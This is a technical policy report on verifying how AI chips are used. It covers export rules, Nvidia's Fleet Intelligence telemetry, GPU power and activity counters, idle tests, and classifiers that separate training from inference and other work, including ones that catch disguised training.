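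Another rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. Licence applicants must screen customers and list certain remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips to verify their performance specifications. These tests take place before export, so they can't show how a buyer uses the chips afterwards.

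### Bills in Congress

As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location-verification mechanism on advanced chips before export. A company with an export licence would have to tell the Bureau promptly if it learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

Those duties would produce a report only when something went wrong, not a regular account of use. Another clause comes closer to a usage audit. It would have the Commerce and Defense Departments study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods". So the bill's drafters saw location as a first step and left open whether chips should also help show what they are computing. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

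In February, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described a separate bill as an attempt to clarify that some foreign remote access to computers in the United States falls under export law. The institute expected the bill to require more checks on customers' identities, and saw a wider shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power. At the end of November, Nvidia was still urging Congress to give the Bureau's new remote-access rule a basis in statute.

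### What cloud providers already record

Cloud providers may hold the most useful records. Their billing records are enough to calculate the most training a customer could have done, without any readings from the chips' counters. Suppose the 20,000-chip operator rents 2,000 chips to one customer for 30 days. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU's threshold.

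A cloud provider needs more information to find out what the chips did, and how much more it can see depends on what it rents out.

If the provider sells a finished service, such as fine-tuning a model on a customer's data, its own software starts the job. The provider knows the work is training because the customer ordered training. Likewise, if it charges for answers from a model it hosts, it knows the work is inference.

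The provider sees less if it rents out whole servers and the customer installs its own operating system. It can still measure the electricity going into the rack and the data passing through its network switches. Most servers also have a small management processor that can report power and temperature without the customer's help. But more detailed counters, such as memory use and the activity of different parts of the chip, usually come through the chip's driver, which runs in the customer's operating system.

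Nvidia's new requirement could be hard to meet on fully rented servers, because Fleet Intelligence needs its agent on the server and the customer decides which programs run there. A neocloud would presumably have to require the agent in its rental contracts or run it at a level the customer can't reach.

Heim and colleagues found that many providers already collect suitable readings. However, providers may not keep them for long. A provider looking for a failing fan may need only a few days of detailed temperature readings, while an auditor checking a training run might need months of them, linked to a particular customer.

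Nvidia has begun asking for some of the business records too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia lists of their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. It has not published these terms and declined to comment on them.

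If the report is right, Nvidia will have a list of expected customers before delivery and, where its agent is running, readings from the chips afterwards. Comparing the two could expose some suspicious mismatches, such as a customer that asked for 500 chips and now occupies 3,000. Taking back chips from late projects might also shrink the idle stock that builds up while companies wait for buildings and power. But Nvidia, which profits from selling more chips, would then hold most of the evidence.

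### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Which chips | Which readings or records | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence as an option | Nvidia Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips that a company enrols | Power, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, link health, faults and settings | Near-real-time; attestation daily or on demand | The company reviews the readings; Nvidia checks attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
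| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement | Nvidia chips at neoclouds outside the US | Telemetry and communication delays, used to verify location and identity | No start date announced | Nvidia, which also visits sites |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Advanced chips in data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and other listed countries | Customers' identity and ownership, and the capacity they can reach | At export, and when a data centre's customers change | Suppliers and data centres, then the Bureau when it considers a licence |
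| Data Center Validated End User status | Chips sent to approved foreign data centres | Company reports and findings from site visits | Periodic reports; visits as agreed | The Bureau and other US departments |
| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Advanced chips for export | Location; signs of diversion or tampering | Promptly after a licence holder learns of a problem | Licence holders, then the Bureau |
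| EU AI Act | Chips used to train a model that passes 10^25 FLOP | The developer's estimate of total training compute | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | The European Commission |
| Cloud providers' own records | Chips that the provider rents out | Customer, chip type, number and hours; often power and network traffic | Continuously, but providers may not keep detailed readings for long | The provider |

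## Reading the counters and telling idle chips from busy ones

An auditor needs several counters to tell which of the operator's 12,000 running chips are working and which are merely switched on. The "GPU utilisation" counter is not enough because, despite its name, it can read 100% on a chip that is doing almost no arithmetic.

### The basic counters

Nvidia's driver software includes a library called NVML and a tool called nvidia-smi, both of which read a chip's basic counters. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings in their experiments on disguised training and found that collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the chips.

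NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, a program running on the chip, was executing. The chip averages this over a sixth of a second to one second, depending on the model. So the counter measures how long the chip was in use, but not how much of it was in use. An A100 has 108 small processors, called streaming multiprocessors or SMs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job running on just one of them can show up as 100% utilisation.

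The kernel doesn't have to be computing anything either. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Samsung SDS that got stuck just before it finished its data. One of its 16 chips ran out of data slightly early and waited for the others to join it in saving the model. The other 15 were still training and waited for it to exchange results with them. For three hours, those 15 chips showed 100% utilisation while the job processed nothing.

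Memory used is the amount of the chip's memory that programs have reserved. It shows that something is on the chip, but not whether it is running. The Samsung job used only about 30% of each chip's memory while training at full speed. By contrast, Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, recorded 14 H100s for 18 days and found an average utilisation of 0.11%, though some held as much as 77 GB.

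Memory activity is the percentage of time the chip spent reading or writing its memory. It updates as often as GPU utilisation and has a similar weakness, because a small but constant flow of data can produce a high reading.

Temperature follows power, but slowly. Vadari estimated that thermal effects link readings over three to five minutes. Temperature also depends on cooling and neighbouring chips, so it is a poor way to detect a pause of a minute or two.

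Clock speed is the number of cycles per second at which parts of the chip run. The SMs on Vadari's H100 ran at 345 MHz with no program loaded. When a program connected to the chip, the clock jumped to 1,980 MHz and stayed there even if the program did nothing. A high clock is therefore good evidence that a program is present, but not that it is working. Since late 2025, operators have been able to prevent the jump with a driver setting.

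The remaining basic readings are the rates at which data moves between the chip and its server in each direction. They rise when a job loads data or saves its progress. But a chip can compute for a long time on data it already holds, so low traffic is weak evidence that it is idle.

### How accurate the power readings are

Power is the most useful of the basic counters, because a chip can't do much arithmetic without drawing far more electricity than it does at rest. Nvidia's data-centre chips measure it with a sensor on the circuit board. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the readings on more than 70 GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter.

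Yang and colleagues found that the error in the readings grew with the power draw and was usually within 5% of it, whereas Nvidia's documentation had put it within 5 watts. A later paper, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), cites Nvidia documentation that also puts the error at 5%. An error of 5% is 35 watts for an H100 drawing its rated maximum of 700 watts, and less than 4 watts for an idle one drawing 72 watts.

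Each GPU's error was also consistent, with the reading rising almost exactly in proportion to the true power, so an auditor can trust a change in one chip's power more than a small difference between two chips. Across thousands of chips the errors may average out, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. If all 12,000 of the operator's running chips drew 700 watts and their sensors all read 5% low, the total would be 420 kilowatts too low, which is as much as 600 chips draw at full load.

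Timing causes a different kind of error. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds but measures power during only 25 of them. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, though its default reading is an average over one second. When Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that switched between heavy and light work every 100 milliseconds, the error in the measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They found no way for a user to control when the measurement starts, which makes it harder for an operator to hide bursts of work in the unmeasured 75 milliseconds.

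None of this matters much for an idle test, because an idle chip's power draw barely changes. The power draw of Vadari's idle H100 varied by less than 0.2 watts within each test. Timing is a bigger problem for people who study very short programs. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that some researchers have had to stretch their programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough readings.

An auditor that receives only one reading a minute could use the chip's running total of energy consumed instead of its power reading. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this total because the one-second power average blurs short events. Subtracting one total from the next gives the energy used between the two readings, including any short bursts of work.

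### From occupied time to arithmetic

NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation describes a finer set of counters, which the company's Data Center GPU Manager can read:

- SM activity is the share of time for which the SMs have work, averaged over all of them. A job that occupies one SM out of 108 scores about 1%. But an SM counts as active even while its work is waiting for data.
- Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units, called Tensor Cores, are active. Similar counters cover the units for ordinary arithmetic at three levels of precision.
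- Memory activity here is a share of cycles, and in practice it peaks at about 80%.
- NVLink traffic is the rate at which data moves over the direct links between chips.

These counters update once a second by default and at most ten times a second. Reading them requires administrator rights, and some older chips can't collect all of them at once. They also conflict with Nvidia's debugging tools, so staff have to pause them while a developer is debugging, which leaves the readings blank. An auditor would want an explanation for any long blank. NVML and nvidia-smi can also read some of the finer counters on chips from the H100's generation onwards, as *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) describes.

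Collecting all this takes little processor time and a manageable amount of storage. Lei and colleagues took readings every second using less than 0.05% of each server's processor time, and stored 20 to 100 MB per server per day. At that rate, the operator's 1,500 running servers would produce 30 to 150 GB a day. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings ten times a second, which used about 0.9% of one processor core and produced about 1.5 GB a day for a server, typically with four chips. That would be around 4.5 TB a day for 12,000 chips. Examining each kernel with a debugging tool slows the work far more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method based on such a tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

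Calculating training compute requires model FLOP utilisation, which none of these counters gives directly. It is the arithmetic a model needs per second divided by the chip's peak speed, and it is usually much lower than GPU utilisation. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, puts model FLOP utilisation at 35% to 45% even for well-optimised models.

A developer normally calculates model FLOP utilisation from the design of its model and the speed of training, which an auditor may not know. Nvidia researchers have found a way to estimate it from two counters. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, use this formula:

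FLOP utilisation ≈ tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ top clock speed)

It works because almost all the arithmetic in AI goes through the Tensor Cores. Suppose one of the operator's chips has a top clock speed of 1,980 MHz, like an H100. During training its tensor activity is 50% and its clock runs at 1,584 MHz:

0.50 × (1,584 ÷ 1,980) = 0.40

That is the 40% assumed for the operator's chips during training. GPU utilisation would probably read 100% on the same chip, and using that figure in the compute formula would give two and a half times the correct answer.

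In controlled tests, the estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding, the extra arithmetic a chip does when a matrix doesn't fit its hardware neatly. The clock reading is a snapshot and can change several times a second, so the auditor has to average many readings. The match was looser on 608 real training jobs, with a correlation of 0.78, but the counters weren't always the source of the error. One job on 288 chips reported 54% utilisation while the counters gave 26%, because the training software had miscounted the model's operations.

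Pedersen and colleagues mention a review of some of Nvidia's own clusters, where model FLOP utilisation in training averaged about 20% over two weeks. An auditor who assumed 50% there, as the European Commission does in its worked example, would overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5. The counters also include the repeated calculations that the Commission lets developers leave out.

### The equivalent counters on Google's TPUs

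Google Cloud's *Monitor TPUs* describes similar readings. "Duty cycle" is the percentage of time the chip was processing, much like GPU utilisation. "TensorCore utilisation" divides the operations performed by the number the hardware could have performed, so it is closer to FLOP utilisation. Other readings give memory used and memory bandwidth as a share of the maximum.

Google also counts chips in three ways. Scheduled chips belong to a healthy virtual machine, active chips are not idle, and the utilised count adds up the fraction of each active chip in use. Ten active chips, each 30% in use, count as three utilised chips.

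Google's software collects TensorCore and bandwidth utilisation all the time, but collects duty cycle and memory usage only while an AI program is running. A missing duty cycle may therefore just mean that the TPU is idle. The page lists no power or temperature readings for TPUs, so an auditor would have to base an idle test on activity.

### What idle and busy chips draw

Vadari measured the first four chips in this table, and Kim and colleagues measured the B300.

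| Chip | On, no program | Program loaded, no useful work | Rated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (PCIe version) | 54 W | 80 W | 300 W |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 350 W |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 700 W |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 1,000 W |
| B300 | about 135 W | about 190 W, while stuck or saving | 1,100 W |

Chips under heavy load draw close to their rated maximum power. The Samsung B300s drew 940 to 1,040 watts while training. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) found that both the B200 and the B300 reached 95% to 97% of their rated power on one image model. On some other image models, though, the B300 drew only 36% to 53%, or roughly 400 to 580 watts. A chip at half power may therefore be fully occupied with work that suits it badly. But even 400 watts is about twice what a stuck B300 draws, which leaves plenty of room to set a threshold between the two.

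### An idle test

During the pauses of five seconds or more that Lei and colleagues counted as idle, every measure of computing and memory activity was below 5% and all traffic was below 1 GB per second. Their aim was to find wasted energy. An auditor checking whether a chip belongs to the idle stock needs a longer period and would benefit from a check on power. A reasonable version would call a chip idle for a given hour if, in every reading:

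1. tensor activity, the activity of the other arithmetic units and memory activity are all below 5%
2. traffic to the server and to other chips is below 1 GB per second
3. power is below 1.5 times the level for that model with a program loaded but no work to do, which gives 183 watts for an H100

Memory use and clock speed then show whether a program is loaded on the chip. If the chip is using only a few megabytes of memory and its clock is at idle speed, no program is loaded. If it is using several gigabytes, a program is loaded.

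The test leaves out GPU utilisation and SM activity because a stuck program can keep both high. The power limit is deliberately loose because Vadari found differences of around 23 watts between servers, whereas a 5% sensor error on a waiting H100 is only about 6 watts. The limit is mainly there to catch contradictions. If the counters show no arithmetic but the chip draws 600 watts, one of the readings is wrong.

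The 5% limit on activity leaves some room for hidden work. Suppose the operator's 8,000 stored chips were switched on, and each stayed just under 5% tensor activity all day. Together they could perform up to 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, as much as 1,000 chips training normally, and would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 289 days. Cheating this way would waste most of the chips' capacity, and an auditor could stretch the 289 days to almost four years by also requiring tensor activity to average less than 1% over the hour.

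### When working chips look idle

Nvidia matched readings from the chips on its research clusters with the job scheduler's records to see which job held each chip. It counted a job as idle only after an hour without activity, because ordinary jobs often left their chips inactive while they downloaded software, waited for data from storage, or read and wrote checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model in training. A service shut down idle jobs automatically, but users could change its time limit to suit their own jobs, which suggests that even an hour was too short for some of them.

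Most pauses are much shorter. Lei and colleagues recorded about 4.6 million pauses of at least five seconds. Half ended within 9 seconds, 90% within 44 seconds and 99% within 14 minutes. The Samsung job stopped for up to two minutes to save its model after every 500 training steps, or about every 41 minutes. A rule that requires a pause of a full hour would exclude nearly all of these. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) uses half an hour below 5% GPU utilisation, which would probably also be long enough to exclude the pauses in most training jobs.

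Chips running inference are harder to tell from idle ones because they wait between requests. Chips that served models in Lei and colleagues' university cluster were loaded but inactive for 61% of their running time. When the researchers replayed records of requests to commercial services, the figure ranged from 14% to 76%. An auditor that took one reading from each of the operator's 12,000 chips could find thousands that looked idle, even though all were serving customers. Over a full hour, most would handle at least a few requests, so the test would classify them as busy.

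A few real jobs would still be classified as idle because they use so little of the chip. On the Princeton University cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, half of the jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity. The auditor can accept these errors because such jobs add very little training compute.

### When idle chips look busy

An H100 with an idle program loaded draws about 70% more power than an empty one. The program's size barely affects this. When Vadari filled up to 64 GB of the chip's memory, the power changed by less than a watt. When Lei and colleagues left a loaded chip inactive for 34 minutes, its power and clock speed stayed high. An auditor who set the power threshold just above the level of an empty chip would therefore count every loaded model as work.

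This kind of idleness can last for hours. On the Princeton cluster, jobs that never used their chips took up 2.8% of the reserved chip time, and most of that was in jobs longer than eight hours.

Nvidia's idle-job rule relied on GPU utilisation, so in Samsung's three-hour failure it would have flagged one chip and missed the other 15. Nvidia plans to replace GPU utilisation with a more precise counter, but that counter also measures whether any part of the chip is active, so it may well miss the same failure.

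Operators can also change the power readings with ordinary settings. The driver setting that stops the clock from jumping removes almost all the extra power a waiting program draws, so a loaded chip can look empty until the auditor checks its memory. NVIDIA also documents a power-smoothing feature that can keep a chip's draw above a chosen floor. If the floor is high, a chip may draw a lot of power during a pause in its work. An auditor should ask for these settings along with the readings.

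### Four records from the operator

Suppose the operator sends hour-long records for four of its chips, which have the same idle and maximum power as an H100. The fourth chip goes through three phases during the hour.

| Record | GPU utilisation | Tensor activity | Memory used | Clock | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty chip | 0% | 0% | 3 MB | 345 MHz | 72 W |
| Loaded model, no requests | 0% | 0% | 60 GB | 1,980 MHz | 122 W |
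| Stuck training job | 100% | 0% | 60 GB | 1,980 MHz | 130 W |
| New training job: downloading software, 18 minutes | 0% | 0% | 3 MB | 345 MHz | 72 W |
| New training job: training, 40 minutes | 100% | 50% | 60 GB | 1,584 MHz | 620 W |
| New training job: saving, 2 minutes | 100% | 0% | 60 GB | 1,980 MHz | 125 W |

Assume that the other activity and traffic readings are close to zero except when the chip is training.

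The empty chip passes the idle test, and its memory and clock readings show that nothing is loaded. The chip with a loaded model also passes, because it draws 122 watts, well below the 183-watt limit. It is idle but could answer a request immediately.

The stuck job also counts as idle, although a test based on GPU utilisation would have classed it as busy for the whole hour. The operator may have logged this hour as training in good faith, because the job was assigned to the chip and nobody had noticed that it had stopped, but the hour added nothing to the model.

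The new training job is busy, since it fails the test as soon as training starts. An auditor who looked only at the first 18 minutes would have seen exactly the same readings as for the empty chip. The hourly averages of 439 watts and 33% tensor activity are also misleading, because a chip working steadily at a moderate pace could produce them too.

The auditor should use the individual readings to work out how much computing the chip did. Forty minutes at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second comes to 9.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Treating the whole hour as training would give 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 50% too high. Either figure counts as training compute only if the chip was training, and the idle test can't confirm that, because it would also have returned "busy" for 40 minutes of heavy inference.

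## Telling training from inference and other heavy work

The new training job in the operator's records failed the idle test for 40 minutes, but a chip serving customers could have failed it too. To tell them apart, an auditor needs some feature of training that other heavy work lacks. Patterns in several readings over time work better than high power draw alone, because some inference draws as much power as training. Rahman and Tajdari used such patterns to build a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, and it identified training with 98% accuracy. But if only a few of an operator's chips are training, most of the alarms from a classifier with that accuracy will be false.

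### Why heavy power use isn't proof of training

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as having the model read it, and roughly three times the energy, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint because an operator can move the energy use around or train less, but can't train without using the energy.

The auditor doesn't know how much text the chip processed. A chip that reads three million tokens does about as much arithmetic as one that trains on a million. If both take an hour, their power readings could be almost the same.

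How closely inference resembles training depends on the kind of inference. A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory again but does little arithmetic with them, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

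*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of a chip's rated power, or 560–630 watts on an H100, and decode at 40–60%, or 280–420 watts. The training job in the operator's records drew 620 watts, so on power alone it could have been prefill. Busy servers also mix the two stages on the same chip, which produces power levels in between. Diffusion models, which generate images and video, add to the overlap with training because they are much more compute-intensive than decode (*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, 2025).

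Training tends to draw more power than inference across a whole fleet. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked within about 3% of the power limit, while inference left about 21% unused. A hall of chips that runs close to its limit for weeks is therefore worth investigating, but a large enough prefill or image service might draw as much power.

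A more refined test would measure arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory, which is high for training and low for decode. To see whether a fixed range could separate training from everything else, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100. They found that 101 of them (35%) fell inside training's range.

The largest group, 115 set-ups, was versions of GPT-2, an early language model, reading prompts. When these used 32-bit numbers, their arithmetic intensity matched training almost exactly. Many image-recognition models also fell within the range once they processed enough images at a time. The researchers deliberately looked for awkward cases, so the 35% doesn't estimate how much real-world inference resembles training. But those cases include reading prompts and recognising images, which are ordinary commercial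 work, so a fixed limit on arithmetic intensity would lead to many false accusations.

### Patterns over time

Training repeats the same cycle for every batch of examples. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this cycle takes about a second in a large run. The chips compute at high power, then draw around 30% less while they exchange results. Chatbot requests arrive and finish at irregular times, so serving them usually doesn't produce such a regular pattern. The weight update also helps distinguish training from inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found it particularly recognisable in very fast measurements of a chip's current.

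Ordinary telemetry shows this cycle poorly. The cycle takes about a second, so readings taken once a second are too slow to follow it. It is also faint on a single chip, which doesn't have to stop and exchange results with others. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, Kimpson and colleagues found that the power varied by only a few watts during the cycle.

One-second readings still show slower patterns. Memory use may climb and then stay level, power may hold steady for minutes or follow the flow of requests, and the chip may pause at regular or irregular intervals. No single pattern is strong evidence, since an inference job can also run steadily and a training job can stall. A classifier can combine many such patterns.

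### What earlier classifiers could do

Researchers built classifiers for computing jobs well before anyone proposed using them to enforce AI rules. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) released records of 3,430 labelled AI jobs from a working supercomputer at MIT. For each job, entrants got about 60 seconds of data on seven GPU metrics, which covered utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

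In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that used data from this supercomputer to tell ten model designs apart. They also cited classifiers that sorted scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power draw alone. This work made it plausible that chip readings could reveal training, but it didn't directly test whether the readings can show that a job is changing a model's weights, which is what a regulator wants to know.

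### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

Rahman and Tajdari tested it on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded only the basic counters, nine readings in all, once a second. For one desktop chip they also checked the power readings against a meter at the wall.

They made 1,404 runs:

- 867 were training. These included conventional training on one chip, training spread over as many as eight, and fine-tuning. The researchers had deliberately disguised 421 of them.
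- 352 were inference, mostly with language models but also with image, speech and other models.
- 185 were neither. These included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

All this took about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

A program first cuts each record into short windows, typically of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features for each one. The classifier uses these features instead of the raw readings. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure how a reading changes over time, for example whether the pattern of power use repeats at regular intervals or how fast memory use is growing.

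The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. Their combined predictions give an estimated probability that the chip is being used for training.

The version of the classifier meant for real monitoring works in two stages. The first separates AI from everything else and uses all the features, because absolute levels of power and memory help to distinguish a language model from, say, a physics simulation. The second separates training from inference. It uses only patterns, such as rhythm and variation, and ignores absolute levels so that it doesn't memorise how much power a particular chip drew while training a particular model.

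The researchers split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on the other four. With the results for all nine GPU models pooled, the classifier labeled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall), and its false positive rate was 3.06%. It was almost as accurate with five-second windows, so an auditor wouldn't have to watch a chip for long.

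A simpler method, logistic regression, scored only 89.8% on the same features. It adds up the evidence from each feature separately, whereas a random forest can also use combinations, such as high power together with unusually steady memory use. So an auditor probably can't replace the classifier with a short list of thresholds that anyone could check by hand.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine GPU models in turn, trained the classifier on the other eight, and tested it on undisguised work on the one held out. It was 100% accurate on eight of the models and over 99% accurate on the B200. Variety in the examples it learns from seems to matter a lot. A classifier trained on one data-centre chip scored above 90% on other data-centre chips, but one trained on a single laptop or gaming chip often scored below 50% on data-centre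 chips.

This helps an auditor who expects operators to buy new chips every year. New software may be harder for the classifier than new hardware. The programs on the ninth GPU model were presumably much the same as those on the other eight, so the classifier had already seen examples of them. In a separate test, the researchers left out one undisguised program at a time and got an average accuracy of 97.6% on the missing program. That is still high, but it is an average over programs the researchers chose.

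### When the operator disguises the training

The 421 disguised runs fall into 20 families, each of which uses a different method to make training look like something else. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it. Testing the classifier on disguises missing from its training data is more useful, because a real operator would have no reason to give the auditor examples in advance.

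Rahman and Tajdari therefore left out each family in turn. On average, the classifier detected 95.2% of the training in the 18 families whose designers didn't know how it worked. The average over all 20 families, including two whose designers could examine an earlier version of it, was 92.2%. The worst result was 43%, for one of those two.

Detection rates varied a lot around the averages. They were below 90% for five of the 20 families, and the worst result without inside knowledge was 59%. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips. Multi-chip training matters most for laws with a compute threshold, since no single chip could come close to 10^25 FLOP in a reasonable time.

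The 43% detection rate is a reason to keep the classifier's details secret from operators, but it may not be a reason to give up on classifiers, because a long run has to escape detection in every window. If each window gave an independent 43% chance of detection, an operator would have almost no chance of going unnoticed for an hour. The windows probably aren't independent, though, since a disguise that works in one may well work in the next. The study doesn't report how often a disguised job escaped detection for its whole length.

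*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a more basic weakness, which is that a classifier trained on examples of forbidden work depends on the auditor having anticipated the disguise. Instead, the operator can declare what its chips do, and the auditor can record what that work looks like and investigate anything that departs from it. Kimpson tested this on measurements of a chip's electric current rather than its counters. The method seems well suited to the 20,000-chip operator, which says that its running chips only serve customers. It would suit a research laboratory much less, because the work there changes every week.

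All the detection rates for disguised training assume that the auditor receives genuine readings, which would take protections in the hardware.

### What the experiment leaves out

Rahman and Tajdari used only one server at a time, with at most eight chips. The runs that regulators worry about use thousands of servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect such large runs to be distinctive too, because they need so much communication, and the high detection rates on several chips suggest the same. But nobody can infer the accuracy for a cluster of 12,000 chips from an experiment with eight.

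The models were also fairly small. The largest one that they trained had 70 billion parameters, well below the size of today's leading models.

A more serious gap for the 20,000-chip operator is that the study includes plenty of language models answering prompts, but no service with many users at once, which is what the operator says its 12,000 running chips provide. The researchers list this as a gap, along with data processing and predictive analytics. If busy multi-user services resemble training more than the tested inference workloads did, the actual false positive rate will be above 3.06%. The experiment also didn't test whether a classifier can recognise a commercial recommender system, which is the distinction that matters for the exemption in the US remote-access rule.

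Finally, every chip came from Nvidia. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) compared the power draw of several makers' chips running the same language model. Decode took roughly 50–60% of rated power on Nvidia's A100 and H100, but 75% on SambaNova's chips, 80% on AMD's MI300 and 100% on Cerebras's CS-3. The Cerebras machine drew the same power for prefill and decode, so it would lack the power swings that help identify inference on an Nvidia chip. An auditor would need new examples for each maker, and perhaps different features.

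### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose 120 of the operator's 12,000 running chips are secretly training and the other 11,880 are serving customers. The auditor takes one 30-second window from each chip and runs the classifier, which performs as well as it did in the experiment.

Correct flags: 120 × 0.989 ≈ 119

False flags: 11,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 364

About a quarter of the auditor's 483 flags are correct, compared with 97.4% in the experiment. The share is lower because only 1% of the operator's chips are training, while well over half of the experiment's runs were training runs.

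The result changes a great deal with the number of chips in training:

| Chips training | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 367 | 0% |
| 120 | 119 | 364 | 25% |
| 3,000 | 2,967 | 275 | 92% |

When 3,000 chips are training, most of the flags are correct. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 96 days, while the 120 chips would need more than six years. False alarms are therefore the biggest problem when looking for small jobs, which matter least under a compute threshold. An auditor enforcing a rule against all unapproved training would still have to catch those jobs.

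The classifier would be useful even with 120 chips in training, because it cuts the number of chips to investigate from 12,000 to 483 and misses only one or two of the 120. But the auditor shouldn't report 483 violations, and can't safely conclude from the number of flags that any training took place. If serving customers produced false flags at a rate of 4% instead of 3.06%, a fleet with no training would produce 480 flags.

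One remedy is to flag a chip only at a higher probability of training, which lowers the false positive rate but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud provider that doesn't want to accuse its customers. With 120 chips in training, nine out of ten flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the rate in the experiment, with no loss of recall.

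Another remedy is to watch for longer. An hour contains 120 separate 30-second windows, so if errors were random, a typical chip not used for training would produce three or four false flags an hour. A rule that required flags in most windows would then rule out almost all such chips and still detect steady training.

However, the errors probably aren't random. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some legitimate inference may have a training-like cycle, for example a pool of servers that only reads prompts, or an overnight job that evaluates a model on thousands of questions. A chip doing such work might look like training in every window, so watching it for a week wouldn't correct the error.

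Those cases need information from outside the chip. Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers to declare what they are running and following up when the classifier's result is uncertain. If the operator can show that the flagged chips belong to its prompt-reading pool, and the pool's size and hours match its customer traffic, the auditor has a reasonable explanation for the flags. The auditor could also add verified examples of that work to the classifier's training data, which should reduce future false alarms.

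### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and write code, involves both inference and training. In each round, the model generates many answers to a set of problems, a phase called rollout. A program or another model then scores the answers. The chips then update the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round starts with the new weights.

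The rollout phase is physically almost the same as inference. It involves only forward passes, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it uses the same software as commercial services. It often takes up most of a job's time. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in jobs with 32-billion-parameter models, rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. Allowing longer answers raised the share above 95%.

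The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers varies too much for an auditor to assume a standard figure. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% and 58% in their own tests, which used shorter answers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training two models in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, weight updates took 41% of the larger model's training time and generation took only 23%. In the second stage, the larger model's answers were longer, and generation took 770 of the 889 seconds in a typical round, or about 87%.

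An auditor who took one random 30-second window from that second stage would most likely see only inference. A continuous record would be much more informative, because it would capture up to two minutes of other work about every 15 minutes. This works only if the same chips do both kinds of work. He and colleagues describe a newer arrangement in which one group of chips generates answers and another updates the weights. The chips in the first group never do a backward pass, so a classifier would correctly label their work "inference" but miss that it is part of a training job.

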